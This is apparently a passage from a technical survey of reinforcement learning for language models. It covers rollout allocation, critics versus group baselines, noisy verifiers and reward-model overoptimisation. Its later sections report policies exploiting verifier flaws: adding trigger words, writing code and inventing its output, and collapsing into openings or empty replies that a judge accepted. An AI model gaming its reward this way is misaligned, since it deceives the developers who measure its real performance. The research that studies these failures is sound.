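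Nguyen and colleagues trained three models with two algorithms and two budgets, and tested them on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. Adaptive allocation raised average accuracy in 19 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in three. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLOO, from 14.8% to 21.8% on the 2024 exam. But some of the baselines look unreliable. With eight responses per prompt and no adaptive allocation, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 3.4% on the 2024 exam with RLOO and 7.9% with Dr. GRPO, although the two methods' advantages differ only by a constant factor. This 4.5-point gap is as large as most of the gains from adaptive allocation.

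Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, test prompts during training instead of predicting their success rates. Their method, Pilot-Commit, first generates a few pilot responses to each of three times as many prompts as it needs. It keeps prompts with pilot success rates from 0.125 to 0.75, generates their remaining responses, and trains on all the responses to those prompts. With 64 responses per prompt and 128 prompts per update, Pilot-Commit uses 12,288 rollouts per update, compared with 8,192 for GRPO and 24,576 for their version of DAPO.

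Pilot-Commit's extra work per update was most worthwhile when groups were large. With 64 or 128 responses per prompt, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many rollouts as Pilot-Commit to reach the same accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. With 16 responses per prompt, the ratio was only 1.0 to 1.4. DAPO reached the target accuracy in six of eight settings, where it needed 2.3 to 4.0 times as many rollouts as Pilot-Commit.

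Pilot-Commit changes the prompts' weights because it uses the pilot responses both to choose which prompts to keep and to compute the update. With eight pilot responses, eight further responses and RLOO advantages, a prompt keeps 97% of its normal weight at a success rate of 0.5, 77% at 0.1 and 33% at 0.9. Kim and colleagues intend some of this asymmetry between hard and easy prompts, since prompts usually become easier during training and hard ones will soon give mixed rewards.

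The method also stops testing a prompt in later epochs once all its pilot responses are correct. With eight pilot responses, a prompt that the policy fails one time in ten has a 43% chance of being dropped this way, and if the policy later gets worse at that prompt, training will not correct it. To save time, Pilot-Commit uses pilot responses from earlier versions of the policy, up to four updates old. Those responses can change the direction of the update as well as the prompts' weights, unless importance ratios correct for their age.

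## When is a learned critic better than averaging more rollouts?

A critic is a second model that predicts the final reward from the text so far. It helps most when each update uses few rollouts, because it removes noise that a small sample cannot average out. But its errors can push the update in the wrong direction, and more rollouts do not correct that. Methods without a critic therefore tend to catch up as batches grow, although on long tasks this can take thousands of rollouts per update.

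### What a critic adds

PPO's critic predicts the baseline that RLOO and GRPO estimate from a group of responses, so PPO can sample one response per prompt and cover more prompts with the same number of rollouts.

A critic also assigns credit to individual tokens. Lambert notes that RLOO and GRPO assign one advantage to the whole response, while PPO assigns a different one to each token. The earlier policy chooses method A or B equally often and succeeds with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. If it chooses A and then makes a mistake, a group baseline of 0.5 gives every token an advantage of −0.5, including the choice of A. An accurate critic predicts 0.5 before the choice and 0.9 after it, so it can give the choice an advantage of +0.4 and attribute the failure to later tokens.

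The critic is usually another language model, about as large as the policy, that outputs a number at each position. A reward model stays fixed during training, but the critic needs an update after every batch because the expected reward changes with the policy (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). Choi and colleagues estimate that a critic of this size roughly doubles the memory and optimisation compute needed for training.

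### Generalised advantage estimation

PPO calculates advantages with a method from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, which they developed for simulated walking robots. Let $s_t$ be the prompt and the first $t$ tokens of a response, and let $\hat V(s_t)$ be the critic's prediction at that point. With one reward $r$ at the end, no discounting and no KL penalty, the change in predicted reward at token $t$ is

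$$\delta_t = \hat V(s_t) - \hat V(s_{t-1}), \qquad \text{with } \hat V(s_T) \text{ replaced by } r.$$

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up this change and the later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 at each token:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^k\, \hat V(s_{t+k}) + \lambda^{T-t}\, r - \hat V(s_{t-1}).$$

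In the second form, the estimate is an average of the critic's later predictions and the observed reward, minus the prediction made before the token. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage of every token but the last is $\hat V(s_t) - \hat V(s_{t-1})$, which depends entirely on the critic. With $\lambda = 1$, the later predictions cancel and the advantage is $r - \hat V(s_{t-1})$, so the critic is only a baseline. Using predictions in place of the observed reward is called *bootstrapping*.

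The observed reward has weight $\lambda^{T-t}$, which depends heavily on length. At the first token of a 1,000-token response, the weight is 0.37 for $\lambda = 0.999$ but less than $10^{-22}$ for $\lambda = 0.95$. Some systems therefore adjust $\lambda$ to the length of the response. Wei and colleagues use $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha T)$, which keeps the weight at the first token near $e^{-1/\alpha}$ for all long responses.

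### Two effects of critic error

A poor baseline adds no bias, but it can add variance. Suppose a single parameter controls the choice between A and B in the example, and the two are equally likely. The true gradient is 0.2. With $\lambda = 1$ and the correct baseline of 0.5, the estimate from one rollout has a variance of 0.0225. If the critic instead predicts 0.8 before the choice, the variance doubles to 0.045, but the estimate's mean is still 0.2.

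Errors in the later predictions matter when $\lambda$ is below 1. Suppose the critic correctly predicts 0.5 before the choice but predicts 0.6 after A and 0.4 after B, when the true values are 0.9 and 0.1.

| $\lambda$ | Average gradient, accurate critic | Average gradient, inaccurate critic | Variance with either critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.0056 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0225 |

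With $\lambda = 0$ and the inaccurate critic, every rollout gives a gradient estimate of 0.05, a quarter of the true gradient, so averaging more rollouts does not reduce the error. With one rollout, the intermediate setting has half the mean squared error of $\lambda = 1$. The two settings have the same error with three rollouts, and the intermediate setting has the larger error with more. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance, because it may leave training at a solution that is not a local optimum, even with unlimited samples.

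Real critics make errors like this one. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, sampled many continuations from points within mathematics responses and compared their success rates with a critic's predictions. The success rates often changed sharply between neighbouring points while the predictions stayed nearly flat. Part of their explanation is that the critic learns from the same final reward $r$ at every position. If $\bar v$ is its average prediction over a response, the squared error splits into

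$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(\hat V(s_t) - r\big)^2 = (\bar v - r)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(\hat V(s_t) - \bar v\big)^2,$$

and the last term penalises any variation within the response. Averaged over unlimited data, the loss is still lowest at the true values, so this term can explain flat predictions only in a critic with limited data, training or capacity. Neighbouring positions also share nearly all their text and produce similar updates.

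Training the critic on only three well-separated positions per response cut its error by 36% at 30% of the way through the response, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. It also improved the policies of both a 4-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model. These runs used $\lambda = 1$, which introduces no bootstrapping bias, so the better critic could only have helped by reducing variance.

### Where more rollouts overtake a critic

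The cosine formula introduced earlier, $c/\sqrt{1+\nu/N}$, gives the value of $N$ at which an unbiased estimator matches the cosine of a critic-based one. Suppose the unbiased estimator has alignment $c = 1$ and noise scale $\nu = 3{,}000$, while the critic-based estimator has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 500$.

| Rollouts per update | Expected cosine, unbiased | Expected cosine, with critic |
|---|---|---|
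| 100 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 3,944 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 30,000 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Setting the two formulas equal gives the crossover,

$$N^* = \frac{c_{\text{critic}}^2\, \nu_{\text{unbiased}} - c_{\text{unbiased}}^2\, \nu_{\text{critic}}}{c_{\text{unbiased}}^2 - c_{\text{critic}}^2} = \frac{0.64 \times 3{,}000 - 500}{1 - 0.64} \approx 3{,}900.$$

In very small batches, using the critic helps as much as collecting almost four times as many rollouts. Relying on the critic less can move the crossover to a much larger number of rollouts. With an alignment of 0.95 and a noise scale of 1,000, the crossover would be about 17,500 rollouts. If longer responses made both noise scales ten times larger, the crossover would also be ten times larger.

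### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

Wei and colleagues tested this account in November 2026 with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. The other runs used the two simulated control tasks described earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with an answer check, and Qwen3.5-4B on terminal tasks. In a terminal task, an agent runs commands for up to 64 turns and hidden tests score the result. PPO used one response per prompt and GRPO usually used 16. The three versions of PPO had $\alpha$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5. These values give the observed reward a weight of almost zero, 14% and 51%, respectively, at the first token of a long response.

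The next table shows how many rollouts per update GRPO needed to catch up. One method "leads" if its average score is higher by more than twice the standard error of the difference, and otherwise the two tie.

| Task | Heavy bootstrapping ($\alpha = 0.1$) | Moderate ($\alpha = 0.5$) | Light ($\alpha = 1.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
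| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO still leads at 16,384 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | PPO loses its lead from 256 | PPO still leads at 65,536 | PPO still leads at 65,536 |
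| Mathematics | GRPO leads from 1,024 | PPO loses its lead from 1,024 | PPO loses its lead from 256 |
| Terminal tasks | Not tested | Tie at 2,048 | Tie at 2,048 |

GRPO generally caught up later on longer tasks and when PPO bootstrapped less, as the formula predicts. Gradient measurements in HalfCheetah also support the explanation. After the first 500 updates, PPO's estimates always had lower alignment than GRPO's, and they had a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. But bootstrapping may not be the main benefit, since PPO with $\lambda = 1$ scored within 0.004 of the lightly bootstrapped version at every batch size in the control tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

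On the language tasks, average test scores were:

| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy | PPO, moderate | PPO, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | – | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9% | – | 37.5% | 38.8% |
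| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9% | – | 39.1% | 38.5% |

The critic also saved compute when batches were small. On terminal tasks, moderate PPO with 128 rollouts per update scored about as well as GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18–29% less compute. These estimates leave out about 50 GPU-hours of critic training before the terminal runs began. For a developer training only one policy, including those hours would raise PPO's total from 91 to about 141, still well below GRPO's 342.

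The terminal results come from one training run per setting. Their standard errors include variation between repeated tests of the finished model but not between training runs, so the size of PPO's lead is uncertain. The lead is less likely to be pure luck because both versions of PPO led at both smaller batch sizes. The policy's learning rate also stayed the same across batch sizes, although the best rate usually rises with batch size, so comparisons between small and large batches are less reliable than comparisons at one size.

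In the language experiments, the critics received information hidden from the policy, such as reference solutions or the grading tests. This need not bias the gradient, because the information does not depend on which token the policy samples next. With this information, the mathematics critic explained 97% of the variance in rewards near the end of a response, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic. Yet average test accuracy differed by at most 0.3 percentage points, so a more accurate critic does not necessarily produce a better policy. None of these experiments used a learned reward model.

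### Why RLHF developers dropped critics

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues made the main early case against critics, and they did use learned reward models. They argued that in RLHF, reducing variance isn't worth the added bias. A pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so they expected its gradients to be less noisy than those of a policy trained from scratch.

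They trained models with 7 billion parameters or slightly fewer to summarise posts and to hold helpful and harmless conversations. GPT-4 then compared the results with reference responses, which gave these win rates:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
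| REINFORCE, running average as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Critic as baseline only, no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

RLOO's extra responses cannot explain the whole gap, because REINFORCE, which doesn't use them, also beat PPO. Using the critic only as a baseline closed most of the gap between PPO and REINFORCE. Since removing clipping hardly changed PPO's training reward, bootstrapping probably caused most of PPO's shortfall. In a separate test with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, each lower value gave a lower reward.

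These results are weaker evidence against critics in general. In the Llama dialogue runs, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses, which suggests that PPO's training had gone wrong. The tested values of $\lambda$ were also far apart. For a 60-token response, $\lambda = 0.95$ gives the observed reward a weight of only 5% at the first token. A weight of 40% would require a $\lambda$ of about 0.985, which was not tested.

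*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) objects that several earlier comparisons tested $\lambda$ too coarsely and could have missed a narrow but important range just below 1. For responses of 8,192 tokens, it used $\lambda \approx 0.999888$ so that 40% of the reward would reach the first token. The comparison reported for DeepSeek-R1, the model that helped popularize critic-free training, included only 0.95 and 1.

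Critics can also fail because of how developers train them. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) points out that an ordinary critic can predict rewards outside the possible range, and that a critic trained on its own later predictions can learn their errors. Its method limits predictions to the reward's range and trains the critic on observed rewards, with one rollout per prompt. It outperformed a standard critic-based method across several model and data set sizes.

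### Predicting value from the policy's internal states

The policy may already contain the information that a critic has to learn. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, at every token. Choi and colleagues' method, POISE, uses linear regression to predict a prompt's expected reward from the hidden states at the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, along with measures of how uncertain the policy was about its next tokens. Training already computes the hidden states, so POISE adds little computation.

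Using a response's own hidden states to set its baseline would bias the gradient. A response that looks correct would tend to get a higher baseline, which would cancel part of the credit it should receive. POISE therefore samples two responses per prompt and predicts each one's baseline from the other's hidden states. As with RLOO, this baseline adds no bias, even if the prediction is poor.

With two responses to a prompt and a success rate of 0.5, RLOO's advantage is 0 half the time and ±1 otherwise, so its mean square is 0.5. A baseline of exactly 0.5 would reduce this to 0.25, and a critic whose prediction was off by 0.2 would still reduce it to 0.29.

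Choi and colleagues first compared the regression with separately trained critics on 20 combinations of models and data sets. The regression had a lower average error on 16 of them and a higher correlation with measured success rates on 18. However, these critics saw only the prompt, while the regression also used information from a response. Both were trained on 4,096 examples, which may be too few for a critic as large as the policy.

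They also included POISE and PPO in the six-task comparison of RLOO and DAPO described earlier. The average scores were:

| Method | Responses per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4% | 48.3% |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| PPO with a full critic, $\lambda = 1$ | 1 | 57.2% | 49.3% |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1% | 49.9% |

POISE's lead over RLOO is good evidence for the predicted baseline, because the two methods were otherwise set up the same way. Its lead over PPO is less convincing. On Qwen3-4B, PPO would be slightly ahead without two logic benchmarks, where POISE averaged 22.3% and PPO 13.5%.

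In a separate experiment on mathematics alone, taking the baseline from the other response improved accuracy. Average accuracy was 50.1% with POISE, which does this, 49.3% with PPO, and 47.5% when the regression used only the prompt. It fell to 40.7% when the regression used the response whose advantage was being calculated.

POISE gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it replaces the critic's baseline but not its token-level credit assignment. Choi and colleagues tested it only with verifiers, and they leave open whether hidden states can also predict noisier, graded rewards.

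## What happens when the rewards themselves are wrong?

When a verifier makes mistakes at random, training usually slows down but still moves the policy in the right direction. Mistakes that the policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous, because the measured reward can rise while real performance stalls or collapses, even if those mistakes were rare at first. Learned reward models have a similar weakness, since choosing the highest-scoring responses also chooses those that the model overrates, and sampling more rollouts doesn't fix either problem.

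### Random errors in a measured success rate

Reward errors cancel out only if their mean is zero, as when human ratings scatter evenly around the right value. A verifier that returns 0 or 1 cannot meet this condition. Even its random mistakes distort the average reward, because they can only lower the score of a right response or raise the score of a wrong one.

Suppose a verifier accepts wrong responses with probability $a$, its false-positive rate, and rejects right ones with probability $b$, its false-negative rate. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the observed success rate is

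$$q = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, a true rise from 0.5 to 0.6 appears as a rise from 0.45 to 0.52. The variance of the rewards hardly changes, but the difference is only 70% as large, so detecting it takes about twice as many samples. If the developer samples the two policies independently and accepts the usual 5% chance of a false positive and 20% chance of missing a real difference, they need about 795 responses from each policy instead of 384.

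A developer who knows both rates can recover the true success rate as $(q-a)/(1-a-b)$. Errors in the rates carry over to the result, and a larger sample does not remove them. If $a$ is really 0.12 but the developer uses 0.10, they will estimate a true success rate of 0.5 as 0.514.

### Random errors in the gradient

Let $r_i$ be the correct reward for response $i$ and $\tilde r_i$ the reward that the verifier gives. Averaged over the verifier's mistakes, $\tilde r_i$ equals $a + (1-a-b)\,r_i$. The leave-one-out baseline contains the same constant $a$, so subtracting it leaves

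$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tilde r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\tilde r_j\Big] = s\,\Big(r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j\Big), \qquad s = 1-a-b.$$

If the verifier's error rates are the same for every prompt, the expected RLOO gradient is multiplied by $s$, which statisticians call Youden's index. When $s$ is between 0 and 1, the gradient shrinks but keeps its direction. At $s = 0$, the verifier accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and the update is pure noise. If $s$ is negative, the average update makes wrong responses more probable, and a larger batch reduces the noise without correcting the direction.

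The weaker signal also raises the noise scale. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the noise scale roughly doubles on a prompt with a success rate of 0.5, assuming an accurate baseline and gradient lengths unrelated to the reward. At a success rate of 0.01, the noise scale rises about twentyfold, because the verifier then accepts about twelve wrong responses for every right one.

With a KL penalty, random errors also change the policy that training aims for. The objective becomes

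$$a + sJ - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = a + s\Big(J - \frac{\beta}{s}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big),$$

so the errors have the same effect as a penalty $1/s$ times as strong. In the earlier yes/no example, where "no" is correct and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy answers "no" 99.96% of the time. With $s = 0.3$, it does so only 69% of the time, and longer training does not close the gap.

### Training with random errors

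*Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues that in GRPO without a KL penalty, the sign of $s$ determines whether a policy learns, and the size of $s$ affects only the speed. Rad, Filom and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with eight responses per prompt, randomly flipping the unit test results. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of held-out problems. The table shows averages over five runs.

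| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $s$ | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results support the prediction about the sign of $s$. They do not show that noisy training eventually catches up, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 updates.

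False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same $s$. One likely reason is that most responses were wrong at the start. At a success rate of 12.8%, a group of eight responses has mixed rewards 27% of the time with only false negatives and 91% of the time with only false positives. With only false positives, most differences in reward are between two wrong responses. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts the reverse late in training, when most responses are right. The policy's error rate should then shrink as $1/t^2$ over time $t$ if there are no false negatives, but only as $1/t$ if there are some.

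Tolerance for random errors varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with flipped rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with flipped rewards on only 30% of questions, although $s$ was still 0.4.

In another study, training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, even though such rewards have an $s$ of zero and the model should learn nothing from them. The gain largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about whether clipping, memorised test problems or the model's existing strength explains the result. A rising score on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that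 a reward is informative.

### Errors that the policy can exploit

The two error rates are averages over the responses the policy currently writes. Training changes those responses, so an error that depends on their content can become more common.

Suppose a verifier accepts every response that contains a certain phrase and judges all others correctly. The policy uses the phrase in a share $t$ of its responses, independently of whether the answer is right. The observed success rate is

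$$t + (1-t)\,p,$$

and the false-positive rate is $t$. At $t = 0.01$, an audit would find an almost perfect verifier, with $s = 0.99$. But the policy can earn the full reward by always using the phrase. The incentive to raise $p$ is proportional to $1-t$, so at $t = 0.99$ it is a hundredth of its original strength. The true success rate then stops improving. If the phrase tends to come with a bad method, the true success rate falls.

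In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built verifiers with errors of this kind. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base to add and subtract decimal numbers. With an exact check, both models' success rates rose from about 20% to about 90%. Besides correct answers, one faulty verifier accepted any response containing "Certainly", and another accepted any response containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report that OLMo's final success rate was 64.3% with the "Certainly" verifier, 0.6% with the "python" verifier and 85.6% with the exact check.

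The model put "Certainly" in front of mostly correct reasoning, but with "python" it wrote code and then made up the output instead of doing the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by averaging the true advantage of responses that contain a trigger. Common triggers with a negative average led to collapse, while common ones with a positive average usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average tended to disappear, because the correct rewards discouraged them before they could spread.

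A lower initial error rate did not guarantee a better result. One verifier accepted answers within a fixed relative distance of the right one, and its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward by accepting errors on only one side of the right answer, but performance was worse, especially for OLMo. This was probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

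False negatives are usually less dangerous than false positives, because a policy that avoids them still has to give a right answer to earn the reward. When one verifier rejected every response in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both still improved at arithmetic, but later than usual. But if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy cannot learn that subject.

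These errors were artificial and confined to one simple task, but policies have also exploited unplanned errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a language-model judge tended to accept the opening words of a solution, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted.

### Error rates of real verifiers

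The next table gives measured error rates. The first two rows are from Gupta and Joshi, and the others are from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025). That paper converted reward-model scores to 0 or 1 and tested them partly on correct answers that had been deliberately corrupted.

| Verifier | Task | False positives | False negatives | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer check | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
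| Language-model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS (programming) | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

Rule-based checks usually err by rejecting right answers in unexpected formats, while unit tests usually err by accepting faulty programs, because an incomplete set of tests can miss the faults.

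Even a moderate false-positive rate can make most accepted responses wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, checked Qwen3-4B's programs on TACO, a hard benchmark. The public tests accepted 12.1% of the wrong programs, but the model wrote so few correct ones that 64.5% of all accepted programs were wrong.

The rates can also change as models improve. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. A developer therefore has to keep measuring the rates on the current policy's responses.

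### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows $a$ and $b$, the reward

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - a}{1-a-b}$$

has the right average for every response. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, an accepted response gets 1.286 and a rejected one −0.143. Right responses then average 1 and wrong ones 0.

Dividing by $s$ multiplies the variance by $1/s^2$. At a success rate of 0.5, the corrected reward in this example has about twice the variance of an error-free reward. With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.5$, it has 99 times the variance, so the correction cannot make a nearly uninformative verifier useful.

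The correction changes training less than it seems to. If the error rates are the same for every prompt, RLOO's baseline removes the constant that the correction subtracts, and the correction's division scales signal and noise equally, like a higher learning rate. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the correction entirely. If training uses a KL penalty, the correction restores the intended balance between reward and penalty. Using separate error rates for each prompt would also restore the prompts' relative weights.

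El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all prompts and trained with a KL penalty. On GSM8K, with random errors at rates $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, correcting for the errors in a version of GRPO without the division raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 69.4% to 71.2%, compared with 74.3% for correct rewards. Llama-3.2-1B rose from 59.8% to 71.0%, above the 65.7% it reached with correct rewards. They suggest that the correction acts as regularisation, but an effectively weaker KL penalty or variation between runs could also explain why Llama did better than with correct rewards.

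For ordinary GRPO, the correction also divides by an estimate of what the rewards' standard deviation would be without verifier errors. With one real reward model, this raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1%. But correcting the rewards and then dividing by their own standard deviation, which should have changed nothing, lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.8%. That drop is larger than the gain, so the gain may be mostly noise.

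The developer also needs labelled responses to estimate the rates. El Mansouri and colleagues' bound for estimating $s$ within a relative error of $\delta$, with confidence $1-\eta$, requires

$$m \ge \frac{2\ln(4/\eta)}{\delta^2 s^2}$$

right responses and as many wrong ones. For 10% error and 95% confidence, $m$ is about 1,800 at $s = 0.7$ and 9,700 at $s = 0.3$. Even perfect estimates would not help against a trigger that the policy has yet to discover. Gupta and Joshi found no test of these corrections against exploitable false positives.

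To avoid directly reinforcing false positives, Xu and colleagues train only on rejected responses, making them less probable. Their method reduces the update when few responses in the group pass, and skips the group when none do. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B trained this way solved 52.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 48.9% when trained with GRPO. This measure favours varied answers, so the result does not show that a single response is more likely to be right.

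### Why high scores include overestimates

A learned reward model's score combines a response's real quality with an error. Suppose the two are independent and both have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 responses then scores 2.5 points above average, but its quality is only 1.25 points above average. The other half of the apparent gain is error, even though the errors average zero over all responses.

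In this case, quality still rises with every extra candidate, but it can fall if the largest errors occur on bad responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any ordinary response. Such a response will appear among 16 candidates 1.6% of the time and among 256 candidates 23% of the time. If selection would otherwise raise the success rate from 80% to 90%, the actual rate is 89% with 16 candidates and 70% with 256, even though the average score keeps rising.

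Training also amplifies errors in the reward. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, overrating a response by half a point raises its probability relative to correctly rated responses by a factor of about 150.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They optimised policies against proxy reward models and tracked both scores. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gain in gold score with the curve that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) writes as

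$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \zeta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ are constants for a given reward model (the paper's symbol for $\zeta$ is $\beta$). The curve rises, peaks and then falls, reaching its starting level at $e \approx 2.7$ times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, but it brought no measurable improvement in the gold score.

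More preference data can make the proxy more accurate, so *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of data to the scaling law. Its formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained from models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The gold standard in both studies is itself a model, so neither study shows how well the same curves describe human judgments.

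GSM8K avoids that difficulty because its questions have known right answers. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal and colleagues applied best-of-N to 1,319 GSM8K test questions. With OASST-RM-2.1, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the average score kept rising with the number of candidates for all three language models, while accuracy peaked and then fell. The table compares accuracy with 256 candidates and with a single response.

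| Language model | Change with OASST-RM-2.1 | Change with Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 points | +23.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 points | +15.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 points | +3.1 points |

The weaker reward model, OASST-RM-2.1, hurt Qwen but helped Gemma, so whether selection hurts depends on both the language model and the reward model.

### What the remedies can detect

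An *ensemble* scores each response with several reward models. Disagreement between the models reveals errors that they don't share. The developer can average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of their spread from the average. Coste and colleagues found that the last two methods, which are more cautious, reduced overoptimisation in both best-of-N sampling and PPO.

Shared errors limit what an ensemble can do. By the design effect described earlier, $m$ models whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ are worth only

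$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading language-model judges were worth about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3. If every model overrates long answers, their scores agree and the ensemble gives no warning.

Uncertainty estimates from a single reward model can flag responses unlike its training data, where its scores are least reliable. But they miss errors in the training data itself, such as annotators' preference for confident answers. Their usefulness depends on whether they match the reward model's actual error on the current policy's responses, and a developer needs new labels on those responses to check this.

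Subtracting an ensemble's spread from its reward score gives a cautious score, but this is a valid lower bound on true quality only if the spread accounts for errors the models share. Schweisthal and colleagues instead bound the improvement in true reward, which they estimate from checked answers. Their bound can detect overoptimisation even when the reward model is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low.

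For Qwen with the weaker reward model, choosing the number of candidates with the highest estimated accuracy led to an average loss of 0.82 points. The safer rule described earlier cut the loss to 0.19 points. But the safer rule also gains less when the reward model is good. For Gemma with the stronger reward model, it gained 20.6 points instead of 22.9.

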